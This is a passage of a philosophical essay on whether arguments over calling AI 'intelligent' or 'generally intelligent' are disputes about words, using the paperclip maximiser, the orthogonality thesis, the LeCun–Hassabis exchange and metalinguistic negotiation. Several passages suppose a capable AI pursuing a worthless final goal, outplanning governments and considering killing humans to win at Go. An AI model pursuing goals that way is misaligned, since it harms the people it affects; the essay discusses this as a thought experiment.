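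This works badly for A and B. As far as the machine is concerned, they have already narrowed the possibilities down to a single world, *w*, so there seems to be nothing left for either of them to rule out. Rudolph's solution is to replace worlds with pairs, each made up of a world and an interpretation, which assigns meanings to words. Let *n* be an interpretation on which "intelligent" has its goal-neutral sense, and *g* one on which it requires good or reasonable goals. The common ground is then:

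{(*w*, *n*), (*w*, *g*)}

"The machine is intelligent" is true at (*w*, *n*) and false at (*w*, *g*). If A and B both accepted A's assertion, only (*w*, *n*) would remain, and if they both accepted B's denial, only (*w*, *g*) would. No pair is compatible with both claims, so A and B disagree, even though they agree that the actual world is *w*.

The model also handles disputes that are partly about facts. Suppose A and B had not ruled out another world, *v*, in which the machine has given up paperclips and adopted reasonable goals. That would give four pairs of world and interpretation. "The machine is intelligent" is true at three of them, because in *v* the machine counts as intelligent on either interpretation. B's denial leaves only (*w*, *g*), so B would be telling A in one sentence both that the machine still wants paperclips and that "intelligent" should not apply to such a thing.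 A listener would have trouble telling which of these A was objecting to.

Real arguments about AI are usually mixed in this way. The model describes what a negotiation is, but someone still has to work out which possibilities the speakers have left open.

### LeCun and Hassabis on "general intelligence"

Two recent public disputes show how difficult this can be. Both are about the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. They differ from the dispute between A and B because they concern how wide a range of tasks an intelligent system must handle, not whether its goals are good. But in both, informed people argue at length over what to call something.

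In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans are bad at because, unlike computers, we don't have enough memory to search through many possible sequences of moves.

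Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains come close to this. He also responded to the chess example, saying that a champion may not play perfectly, but it is amazing that a brain which evolved for hunting and gathering can play so well, or that humans invented chess at all.

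LeCun responded that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". He then co-wrote a paper arguing that the field should change its vocabulary, which suggests that the two sides were not merely talking past each other. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors claim that much of the disagreement about AGI comes from terminology rather than evidence. They propose that a useful definition of the field's goal must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess, and they argue that each leading definition fails at least one of these tests.

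Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task that humans can. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this as inconsistent, because a definition tied to human abilities is not general. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as too general, because it covers every computable environment and no system with finite resources could do well in all of them. In support they cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem.

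Their replacement is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the ability to adapt so as to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system picks up new skills. They leave it to others to say what makes a task useful. The word "useful" brings a value judgement into the definition, but the judgement is about the tasks a system could learn and not about the system's goals, so the definition is no closer to the goal-laden sense. A paperclip maximiser would qualify if it could quickly learn medicine when doing so helped it to make paperclips.

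LeCun seems to think of intelligence and goals as separate. On the same podcast, he dismissed fears of superintelligent AI by saying, "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate." A could agree with this but might draw a less comforting conclusion from it.

LeCun and Hassabis appear to agree about most of the relevant facts, including that computers beat us at chess and that finite systems have to specialise. One apparent exception is whether the brain is roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Goldfeder and colleagues call this "far from an obvious fact", but add that it would make no difference if it were true, because people with limited time, memory and attention could still handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Since one side can concede this point without changing its conclusion, the dispute probably doesn't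 depend on it.

Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that definitions of AGI based on human abilities are popular but object to them anyway, so the dispute is not about how people actually use the phrase. They also anticipate the complaint that this is just semantics, and reply that "semantics are extremely important" when a whole field is choosing its goal, since researchers who think of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. This argument is about which concept a word should express, so it supports reading the original exchange as a metalinguistic negotiation over "general".

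The paper is slightly different because it openly recommends a term. This makes it a metalinguistic proposal, like the RAND expert's advice to say "keyboarding".

Some of the disagreement is about what particular kinds of AI system will be able to do, not about vocabulary. LeCun called predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional" and does not expect language models alone to reach it. Fortune (2026) reports that in January, Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50% and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs. According to The Decoder, he said at a Google event later in 2026 that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Although these forecasts use the disputed term, no definition will settle the different expectations behind them.

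### The claim that AI is already generally intelligent

The other dispute began in February 2026, when *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that current AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. The title describes the evidence for human-level intelligence in AI as "clear".

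The commentary starts from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, think the way humans do or surpass them. No individual person meets all of these conditions.

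The evidence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty. The lowest is roughly the level needed to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people over text that it is human. In a 2025 study, judges thought the language model GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time. The next tier requires expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four authors argue that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

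Some critics replied that the authors had changed the meaning of the term. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that good test results do not establish this. The complaint about the original meaning is descriptive, since it concerns how people have used the term. They also make claims about what AI can do, such as that language models struggle with long chains of reasoning and that the models' mathematical results mostly recombine existing techniques. If the disagreement were only about those claims, better AI would end it, and AI has progressed a good deal since they wrote.

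But they have a further objection that better results would not answer. They argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour, and that the process is what matters. For example, pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they have never seen, but we do not conclude that pigeons reason abstractly. In one experiment they describe, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people, but they used different criteria and were confident where people withheld judgment because the evidence was thin.

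This objection is in tension with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' appeal to history. They present Legg and Hutter's definition as a statement of the original standard, but that definition measures only how well an agent performs, not how it does so. By asking for the right kind of process, they recommend a stricter concept than the one they cite. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this same definition because nothing could satisfy it.

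Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that a big enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could match a person's typed responses without being intelligent. He concluded that intelligence is not just a matter of behaviour. Daniel Story thought the definition shifted during the argument. It begins with the tasks humans can do, but when critics say that some of those tasks require a body, the authors accuse them of bias towards humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains of a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and criticises the question more than the answer.

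Kenny Easwaran pointed out that the authors assume humans have general intelligence. They mention the view that nobody has it, which is essentially LeCun's, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The commentary therefore addresses only whether AI has reached the standard that humans are supposed to meet.

Will Conner's objection comes closest to the dispute about goals. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes, which would rule out language models that act only when a user asks them to. The authors had replied to this kind of worry by comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Conner thought this reply was much too quick. But he was asking only whether a system can form its own goals, and the paperclip machine could form many new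 instrumental goals and still have a worthless final goal.

This makes the dispute hard to classify, and the participants disagree about how to classify it. The commentary presents its conclusion as supported by the evidence, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that it depends on a redefinition. Rudolph calls a case like this a contested metalinguistic negotiation. Her main example is the 1619 Project, a collection of essays about slavery that *The New York Times Magazine* published in 2019. One essay said that a primary reason the American colonists declared independence was to protect slavery. A group of historians demanded a correction, insisting that the claim was a matter of fact, while the magazine's defenders called it a matter of interpretation. Rudolph assumes that both sides agreed about what individual colonists had said. They could still disagree about how many colonists must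 have had a motive for it to count as a primary reason of "the colonists".

Rudolph thinks that most contested cases involve a negotiation, even if one side fails to see it, though she allows that the side that insists on the facts may be partly vindicated. That seems right for the *Nature* commentary as well. The commentary concedes that there is no clear test for general intelligence and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". If so, test results can show how capable a system is, but people will still have to decide whether to call that much capability "general intelligence". The facts still matter, since no reasonable threshold would count a pocket calculator as generally intelligent.

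### The objection that speakers are not arguing about a word

Maudlin would probably say he was arguing about intelligence, not the word "intelligence", and B might say the same. People often deny that they are arguing about words, and several philosophers regard this as a serious problem for Plunkett and Sundell. Herman Cappelen objected in 2018 that people who argue about whether waterboarding is torture are arguing about torture, not the word "torture". He thought the theory was wrong about both what such people care about and what they would accept as settling their dispute.

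Plunkett and Sundell (2021), in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error*, admit that many speakers would resist their account, but reply that it agrees with those speakers more than it seems to. People who argue about "torture" usually do care more about the world than about words, and they may care most about whether anyone should waterboard prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell claim only that these people express that disagreement through another one, about how to use a word. A speaker who denies even this is mistaken about linguistics, and people can speak a language perfectly well without accurate theories about it. Speakers may also have a motive for denying it, because an audience that thinks an argument is only about words may stop taking it seriously.

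*Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language* (2022) answers Cappelen more directly. It distinguishes the disagreements that people have from the one that a particular exchange immediately expresses. B may worry that people will trust a machine that does not deserve it, and this worry may matter far more to B than any point about English. B's sentence can still be, in the first instance, part of an argument about the word "intelligent".

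This answers the complaint about what people care about fairly well, but a harder version of the objection concerns whether speakers understand each other. In *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* (2023), Odrowąż-Sypniewska argues that Plunkett and Sundell have to treat otherwise competent speakers as massively blind to what they are saying and communicating. She thinks this is too much to accept. She also argues that two people who seem to contradict each other can convey something about a word only if they know that they mean different things by it. Metalinguistic negotiations would then be much less common than Plunkett and Sundell suppose.

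Other critics make a similar point using the principle of charity, on which we should interpret people as reasonably rational and well informed. Suppose B believes that A means the same thing by "intelligent" as B does. If B's concept requires reasonable goals, then B must think that A is crediting the paperclip machine with reasonable goals. But B doesn't take A to believe anything so bizarre, so either B realises that A means something else, or we have got B's concept wrong. The critics conclude that if people still insist, after careful reflection, that they mean the same thing, we should usually believe them and look for a shared concept that is hard to apply.

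This objection is stronger than Cappelen's, because it is easy to accept that people have mistaken theories about language but much harder to accept that they constantly misunderstand each other and fail to notice when somebody explains. The critics admit, however, that they have not shown how many speakers would keep rejecting the explanation. Someone who at first insists that the argument is about intelligence itself may, after hearing the two senses explained, say that of course A means something different and that this is the problem.

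Awareness of the difference would also help explain how listeners understand the message. In *How to have a metalinguistic dispute* (2021), Poppy Mankowitz proposes that they use the kind of reasoning the philosopher Paul Grice described, asking what a cooperative speaker could be trying to convey. In the paperclip case, A knows that B has not forgotten what the machine can do, so if B still denies that it is intelligent, A can infer that B is objecting to the use of the word.

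### How well the reading fits disputes about orthogonality

The objection is much weaker against disputes about the orthogonality thesis, because participants tend to define their terms. Bostrom states his goal-neutral definition, and Müller and Cannon name the two kinds of intelligence they discuss separately. Readers of these definitions can't easily believe that everyone means the same thing, so Odrowąż-Sypniewska's condition is met. A and B also meet it, since they understand each other's use of the word and continue to disagree.

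But openly stated definitions raise another problem for the metalinguistic reading. Readers have to accept a writer's stipulated definition in order to assess the claims that use it. A critic who says that the orthogonality thesis is false because nothing devoted to paperclips is intelligent has not refuted Bostrom's thesis, which uses "intelligence" in the sense he stipulated. If the critic hasn't noticed the definition, the two are talking past each other. If the critic has noticed it and openly objects to it, they are debating terminology, and each side contradicts what the other literally says. Neither case is a negotiation in Plunkett and Sundell's sense.

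Many critics accept the definition, or something close to it, and argue about the facts. Morari starts from a goal-directed definition of intelligence and still denies that a physical paperclip maximiser could exist. Häggström disagrees with Müller and Cannon about whether a machine that reflected on its final goal would abandon it. That question would remain even if they all agreed on another name for the ability to reflect. Describing these as disputes about a word would ignore most of what the participants wrote.

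A stipulation and an objection to it also may not always conflict. Bostrom needed a term for one argument, and his definition does not commit him to any view about how newspapers or governments should use "intelligence". B might be concerned only with those wider uses. Bostrom could then keep his definition in his paper and B could object to the word everywhere else without the two disagreeing. A negotiation requires an A who also wants the goal-neutral sense to prevail outside the paper, or a B who thinks that it does harm even inside it.

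People like this probably exist, because stipulated definitions are often lost when others repeat the claims that rely on them. A book may define "superintelligence" carefully in its first chapter, but many people who repeat its conclusions will leave out the definition. Someone who then says on the radio that a machine with the goal of making paperclips would be "stupid" may know well how the book defines the word. The metalinguistic reading fits that remark much better than it fits Häggström's exchange with Müller and Cannon.

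## What is left to disagree about once the word is removed

People arguing about powerful machines often mix two disagreements, one about what the machines will do and one about what to call them. A simple way to separate the two is to forbid the word "intelligent" and see whether the speakers can still state a disagreement. Chalmers explains this method and what its results can show in *Verbal Disputes* (2011).

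### What makes a dispute verbal

Chalmers begins with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what you mean by "goes round". In one sense he does, because he passes to the north, east, south and west of it. In another sense he does not, because the squirrel always faces him, so he is never behind it or to its side. Once people distinguish these two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

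Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal if the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in it and the dispute "arises wholly in virtue of this disagreement". If the disagreement about meaning explains only part of the dispute, the dispute is partly verbal.

A dispute can fit this definition even when the parties mean the same thing. Suppose everyone arguing about the squirrel intends to use "go round" as their community does, and the community uses it in only one sense. Then they all mean the same thing and some of them have said something false, but the argument is just as pointless as before. Chalmers calls such a dispute broadly verbal, and reserves "narrowly verbal" for disputes in which the parties express different propositions. An externalist may insist that A and B mean the same by "intelligent" because they belong to the same community. Even if that is right, their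 dispute could still be broadly verbal, so we can apply Chalmers's test without first settling what determines a word's meaning.

A verbal dispute can still be important. In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he has received what he paid for depends on what counts as an "argument". Chalmers therefore calls a dispute *merely* verbal only when nothing important depends on how people use the word.

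### The method of elimination

In this method, the parties stop using the contested word and its obvious synonyms, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about. This disagreement must be part of the original dispute and must not be verbal. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. If they cannot find one, the dispute was wholly verbal, unless the banned word was so basic that they have no other way to state their disagreement.

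As a rough guide, a new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it either way would settle the old one between reasonable people. Two people who dispute whether a defendant is a murderer may find that, without the word, they disagree about whether he was holding the knife. If they settle that, they will probably agree about whether he is a murderer.

Chalmers does not count a remaining disagreement as part of the original dispute if resolving it would settle that dispute only by settling what the word means. For example, two astronomers who agree about Pluto's size and orbit may disagree about whether it is a planet, and also about whether astronomers should respect traditional names. The disagreement about names is not part of the dispute about Pluto, because resolving it could settle that dispute only by settling what "planet" means.

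For disputes of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends a version he calls the "subscript gambit". Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can call these freedom<sub>1</sub> and freedom<sub>2</sub> and stop using "freedom" on its own. If they then disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom<sub>2</sub>, they have found a real issue. If they agree about what each kind of freedom makes possible and how valuable it is, their original dispute was probably verbal.

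### Other accounts of merely verbal disputes

Not all philosophers distinguish verbal from substantive disputes as Chalmers does. In *Merely Verbal Disputes*, Jenkins (2014) argues that two people are having a merely verbal dispute if they sincerely appear to disagree, but do not disagree about the subject matter and only appear to because they use some piece of language differently.

Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that Jenkins's definition is hard to apply without a way to identify the subject matter. In Miller's example, a large group in a Dublin pub in 2016 is discussing the American elections and has split into two conversations. Somebody at one end of the table says that Bernie Sanders won with 79.6% of the vote, and somebody at the other end says no, he won with 69.8%. Both are right, because the first is talking about the Alaskan primary and the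 second about the Hawaiian one. To see that they agree about the subject matter, we first have to know that they are talking about different elections, and the definition does not tell us how to find that out.

Miller replaces the subject matter with Stalnaker's common ground, the assumptions that speakers share in a conversation. On this account, a dispute is merely verbal if each speaker already accepts what the other is trying to say but does not realise it because the two use language differently. The speakers must also not be trying to disagree about language. If they are trying to do so, Miller calls the dispute "non-merely verbal" and notes that such disputes are closely related to metalinguistic negotiation.

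*Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* (Balcerak Jackson 2014) treats a merely verbal dispute as a defective conversation. As Miller describes the view, the defect is that there is no question both parties accept and are trying to answer. In the pub example, one person is answering a question about Alaska and the other a question about Hawaii.

All these accounts fit the opening of the exchange between A and B, if neither has noticed the ambiguity. They differ over what happens once A and B notice it and carry on. For Miller, the dispute is no longer merely verbal, because A and B now realise that they accept each other's claims about the machine and are deliberately disagreeing about language. For Balcerak Jackson, they may now share the question of what "intelligent" should mean. Jenkins's verdict depends on whether the subject matter is still just the machine or now includes the word. Chalmers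 would say that the dispute is still verbal, but merely verbal only if nothing important depends on the word.

These differences are mostly about how to use a label, and Chalmers warns against having a verbal dispute about the meaning of "verbal dispute". More important, Balcerak Jackson argues that a merely verbal dispute can be about a substantive question. Two people might talk past each other about whether mental states are brain states, but it would not follow that the question has no answer. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* likewise concludes that there is no strict logical relation between whether a dispute is merely verbal and whether its subject is substantive. So even if A and B are talking past each other, we would learn nothing from that about whether a very capable machine could care only about paperclips.

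### The paperclip exchange without "intelligent"

Suppose A and B cannot use the words "intelligent", "superintelligent", "clever", "smart" or "stupid". They still agree that the machine can outplan any government and that its final goal is worthless. They could also use subscripts, with "intelligent<sub>1</sub>" for the goal-neutral sense and "intelligent<sub>2</sub>" for the sense that requires good or reasonable goals. Both would then say that the machine is intelligent<sub>1</sub> but not intelligent<sub>2</sub>.

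A and B have no disagreement left about the machine because the example stipulates that they agree about everything it will do. Real speakers rarely agree on so much. When they stop using the word "intelligence", they may find that they disagree about a prediction, about what the machine has reason to do, or only about which concept the word should express.

The prediction is about whether a very capable agent that starts out pursuing paperclips for their own sake would ever revise that goal and act on the new one. Müller and Cannon list four ways it might fail to: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do so, reflect on them without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They find all four implausible, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

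Häggström rules out two of the four by definition. A superintelligent machine must be able to reflect on its goals, since humans can. It also cannot fail to act on its goals, because its goals are whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often such a machine would reflect on its final goal, but he doubts that reflection would often change that goal.

The word "goal" can also cause trouble. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that such a machine would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips, but something like the goal of making paperclips until it found a worthier one. If we describe every such change of mind this way, no machine could count as giving up its final goal because it found that goal unworthy, whatever it did. Häggström later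 concedes that his answer is a little circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals of this kind.

Chalmers recommends repeating the method when a new contested word turns up, so we can ban "final goal" too. Stuart Armstrong offers an informal criterion in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), a defence of the orthogonality thesis. An agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances has ice cream among its goals. This turns the prediction into a question about behaviour. Suppose a machine has made paperclips in every setting anyone has put it in, and can follow any argument a philosopher can. People can disagree about whether it will stop when it hears the best arguments for doing something else, without using any of the disputed words.

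The normative question is whether the machine has reason to stop making paperclips, whatever it will in fact do. Someone who predicts that it will make them for ever can still think it has overwhelming reason to stop, and someone who predicts that it will switch to something else need not think it has any reason to.

Müller and Cannon imagine a machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. It might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. They ask why a machine capable of such thoughts could not also realise that killing all humans has "negative utility". Häggström replies that this depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, then killing everyone does not have negative utility when the number of wins stays the same, and a more capable machine would be less likely to mistakenly think it does. If it means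 more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can accept that killing everyone has negative utility and not care.

Häggström in effect removes the disputed phrase, leaving the question of whether the machine ought to care. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral truths, may say it should. That would not settle the prediction, because the machine might never discover those truths, or might discover and ignore them.

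The normative question may be impossible to state without words like "reason" and "ought". Chalmers discusses a similar case in which a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, agree about all the non-moral features of an act but disagree about whether it is right. They can use subscripts to separate their two senses of "right", and then of "ought", but once they run out of moral words, they can no longer say what they disagree about. Chalmers thinks they have reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that nobody can state the disagreement in simpler terms, and he does not conclude that their dispute is verbal. Plunkett and Sundell's account had difficulty with the same kind of word.

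Chalmers rarely accepts that a word is bedrock, which makes it hard for B to claim that "intelligent" is bedrock as well. If two people agree about everything else to do with a vehicle and disagree only about whether it is a "car", nobody would think they have reached a deep truth about cars. B is in a similar position, because B can say that the machine's goal is worthless and that the machine has reason to give it up, which are B's two complaints, without using the word "intelligent".

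B may still ask whether intelligence<sub>1</sub> or intelligence<sub>2</sub> is *really* intelligence. Chalmers considers this kind of reply to his method in general and finds it hard to see what could depend on the answer, apart from how people use the word. If somebody offered a prize that paid out only if James's man goes round the squirrel, the answer would be worth money, but we could find it just by working out how people use "go round". A dispute about the exact location of a particle is different. Normally nothing depends on that either, but if the location affected whether an asteroid would hit the earth, we couldn't find it by studying language.

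When people agree about the prediction and the normative question but still disagree about whether to call the machine "intelligent", they disagree about which concept to use.

### Two people who disagree only about the word

Nadia and Tom are writing a school textbook about AI. They agree that a sufficiently capable paperclip machine would keep making paperclips for ever, and that no argument would persuade it to stop. They also agree that it would have overwhelming reason to stop, because the suffering it caused would matter whether or not the machine cared. In the glossary, Nadia defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many settings. Tom crosses this out and writes that intelligence also requires goals worth achieving. Nadia complains that the paperclip machine in chapter three would no longer be intelligent, and Tom says he changed the definition for that reason.

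No experiment would help them, since they expect the same results, and a moral argument wouldn't help either. They could print both definitions and number them, as Chalmers might suggest, but they might then argue about which should come first or which the other chapters should use.

Now suppose their colleague Priya likes Nadia's definition but thinks the machine would get bored of paperclips, or see that they were pointless, and take up something else. Nadia and Priya use "intelligent" in the same way but disagree about what the machine would do, so they would disagree just as much if they stopped using the word.

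The word can also make people seem to agree when they do not, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement. Tom and Morari might both say that nothing devoted to paperclips is intelligent, but Morari, unlike Tom, denies that a capable machine with that goal could exist. This is a much bigger disagreement than the one between Tom and Nadia.

### Writers who have already done without the word

Several writers on AI have used some version of elimination. Chalmers himself did so in 2010, when he examined an argument for the "singularity", a rapid rise in machines' abilities to far beyond the human level. The usual argument is that a machine more intelligent than people could design one more intelligent than itself, which could do the same, and so on. Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers rebuilt the argument without that notion.

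The new version relies on two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying: if one system has more of G than another, the best systems it can build also have more of G than the best the other can build, by at least the same proportion. H is a capacity we care about, and a large enough increase in G will bring a given increase in H. For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning ability.

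Let G<sub>0</sub> be the human level of G, and suppose people can build a system with a level of δG<sub>0</sub>, where δ is greater than 1. Because G is self-amplifying, that system can build another whose level is higher again by a factor of at least δ. After *n* generations, the level is:

G<sub>*n*</sub> ≥ δ<sup>*n*</sup>G<sub>0</sub>

None of the steps in Chalmers's argument depends on what "intelligence" means. If each generation were 10% better than the last, the forty-ninth would have more than 100 times the human level of G. H would also rise, though not necessarily by as much. The process could fail if returns diminish, if a disaster occurs, or if people or machines choose not to build the next system. Chalmers thought the last was the most likely obstacle.

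G can stand for a capacity such as programming ability, which people can test without first agreeing on what intelligence is, so it is not just "intelligence" reduced to a single letter. Somebody who hears that machines will become more and more "intelligent" may also assume that they will become wiser. Using G and H makes that assumption easier to notice, because one has to ask separately whether each capacity H rises with G. Chalmers thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

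We can state the prediction about paperclips in the same way by letting H be the tendency to adopt reasonable final goals. Chalmers was unsure whether goals improve with reasoning ability. He leaned towards David Hume's view that the two are independent, rather than Kant's view that a fully rational agent would also be moral. He thought the answer might have enormous practical consequences.

Armstrong goes further and proposes replacing "intelligence", which he says has "too many connotations", with "efficiency". By this he means the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the familiar terms because they are well established, but treats "superintelligence" as a synonym for "superefficient algorithm". He cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, not whether its inner workings fit a definition of intelligence.

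Armstrong's case for the orthogonality thesis can also be made without the old word. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient algorithm in the real world could have. They must also believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every motivation to build an algorithm with that goal would fail. He finds these claims extraordinarily strong. B can accept his whole argument, since B has never denied that efficient machines could have terrible goals.

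Müller and Cannon write intelligence<sub>i</sub> for instrumental intelligence and intelligence<sub>g</sub> for general intelligence, which makes it easy to see whether an argument switches from one to the other. Häggström doubts that the two are different. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental. They still disagree about the prediction, whichever labels they use.

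### What elimination cannot settle

Elimination works well for Häggström, Müller and Cannon because their main disagreement is about machines. But Nadia and Tom disagree about how to define "intelligence", and elimination leaves them unable to say so, because Chalmers bans mentioning the contested word as well as using it. Tom might say instead that they disagree about the second word in their book's title, *Artificial Intelligence*, but he would still be mentioning the word.

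Their dispute is wholly verbal by Chalmers's definition, but as with the two caterers who argued about "chips", that does not mean they have no disagreement. A test that removes a word to find disagreements about other things will miss a disagreement about the word itself.

Chalmers accepts that questions about what words ought to mean, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called "the ethics of terminology", are important and "certainly substantive". He thinks the dispute over Pluto is best understood as a question of this kind. Astronomers know the relevant facts about Pluto, but "planet" has both a scientific and a cultural role, and they have to decide whether the word should include Pluto. Perfectly rational beings might not care which word went with which concept, but Chalmers says that for people like us, the accepted meaning of a key term affects which concepts stand out, which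 questions are easy to ask and which inferences seem natural.

Chalmers agrees with Plunkett and Sundell on more than their different emphases suggest. Chalmers wants people interested in machines to set the verbal question aside, which is good advice for anyone trying to predict what a machine will do. Plunkett and Sundell ask why people so often refuse to set it aside, and whether they are unreasonable to refuse.

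Armstrong's replacement word, "superefficient", can be used to test whether A and B care about the word "intelligence" itself. Suppose A offers to call the paperclip machine "superefficient" instead of "superintelligent". B would probably accept at once, even though A would still be saying the same thing about the machine. If A then wants "superintelligent" back, A must want the word for something besides describing what the machine can do.

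## Why people want the word "intelligence" for their own concept

People admire intelligence. They boast of it in their children, select for it in schools and armies, and tend to listen to those who have more of it. The word "superefficiency" lacks this prestige. If A replaces "superintelligent" with "superefficient", listeners will not feel the same awe or alarm. Similarly, if B coined a word for intelligence with good goals, such as "benelligence", A would readily agree that the machine has none. But the machine would still have the prestige of being called "intelligent", which is what B objects to.

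When the definition of a word changes, people usually keep using the word to praise, rank and make decisions. Suppose a school gives an annual prize to its most intelligent pupil, and a new head teacher redefines "intelligent" to include kindness. The school still holds the ceremony and the winner's parents are still proud, but a different child may win. If the head teacher instead created a prize for the same qualities under an invented word, it would not have the same prestige, at least not for many years.

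New words also rarely catch on. In a large collection of American English from 2015 to 2017, Hansen found seven uses of the RAND expert's "keyboarding" and 2,136 of "typing". Somebody who wants a concept to influence how people think therefore has a practical reason to attach it to a word people already use.

### Persuasive definitions

The philosopher Charles Stevenson described this kind of redefinition in 1938. A persuasive definition, he wrote, "gives a new conceptual meaning to a familiar word" but leaves its emotive meaning much the same (quoted in Aberdein 1997, *Persuasive Definition*). The conceptual meaning is what the word describes, and the emotive meaning is its power to arouse feelings. Stevenson added that the speaker, consciously or not, aims to change what people care about.

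Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" at first meant widely read and familiar with the arts. People admired these qualities so much that the word became a compliment. Then someone who cared more about imaginative sensitivity announced that it was the "true meaning" of "culture", though nobody had used the word in quite that way before. If the others accepted the definition, they would start to admire sensitive people more and well-read people less.

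Stevenson thought that "real" and "true" were often signs of a persuasive definition. Aldous Huxley had already mocked the habit in a novel, where a character says that "true temperance," to the brewers' trade papers, means claret with every meal and three double whiskies after dinner. B similarly says that real intelligence would see how pointless paperclips are. Pearce chooses his words more carefully with "full-spectrum" intelligence, though the phrase still suggests that ordinary intelligence is incomplete.

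Stevenson did not count a new definition as persuasive in this sense if the person offering it only wanted to draw a distinction and did not mind which word they used for it. This exception covers Armstrong, who was willing to replace "intelligence" with "efficiency", but it does not cover A if A insists on having "superintelligent" back.

Stevenson was an emotivist, who thought that moral language works mainly by expressing and influencing attitudes. Aberdein shows that Stevenson's account of persuasive definition does not depend on emotivism. It requires only the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's sense and its tone, the overtones that don't affect whether a sentence is true. "Dog" and "cur" differ in tone. A persuasive definition changes a word's sense or reference and takes advantage of its unchanged tone.

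A's definition is persuasive, just as B's is, because it reserves the prestige of "intelligence" for skill at achieving goals. People who are used to this definition may not notice that it is persuasive. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* criticises Stevenson for a bias in favour of established definitions. In one of his examples, two people discuss a friend who has little education but a lot of imagination. One says the friend lacks culture, and the other says he has a deeper culture than most. Stevenson accuses only the second of persuasion, but the first is also trying to influence what people think of the friend, using an older definition.

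Persuasive definitions can also be legitimate. Aberdein cites a remark attributed to Gandhi that in a true victory the defeated do not hate the victor. This misleads nobody, and it suggests an argument for thinking of victory that way. Aberdein proposes that people who redefine a word should state which theory their definition relies on, and justify it. If their argument depends on the definition, they should also explain why the new sense belongs to the disputed word rather than to a new one. B therefore has to show why the word "intelligence" should require good goals, not only that good goals matter. A also has to give a reason if A wants everyone to adopt the goal-neutral sense.

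### Lexical effects and essentially contested concepts

Stevenson treated a word's emotional force as part of its meaning. Cappelen uses a broader notion, lexical effects, for the effects a word has on people that do not come from its meaning. Companies spend a lot on brand names, for example, because a name can change how people feel about a product without telling them anything about it.

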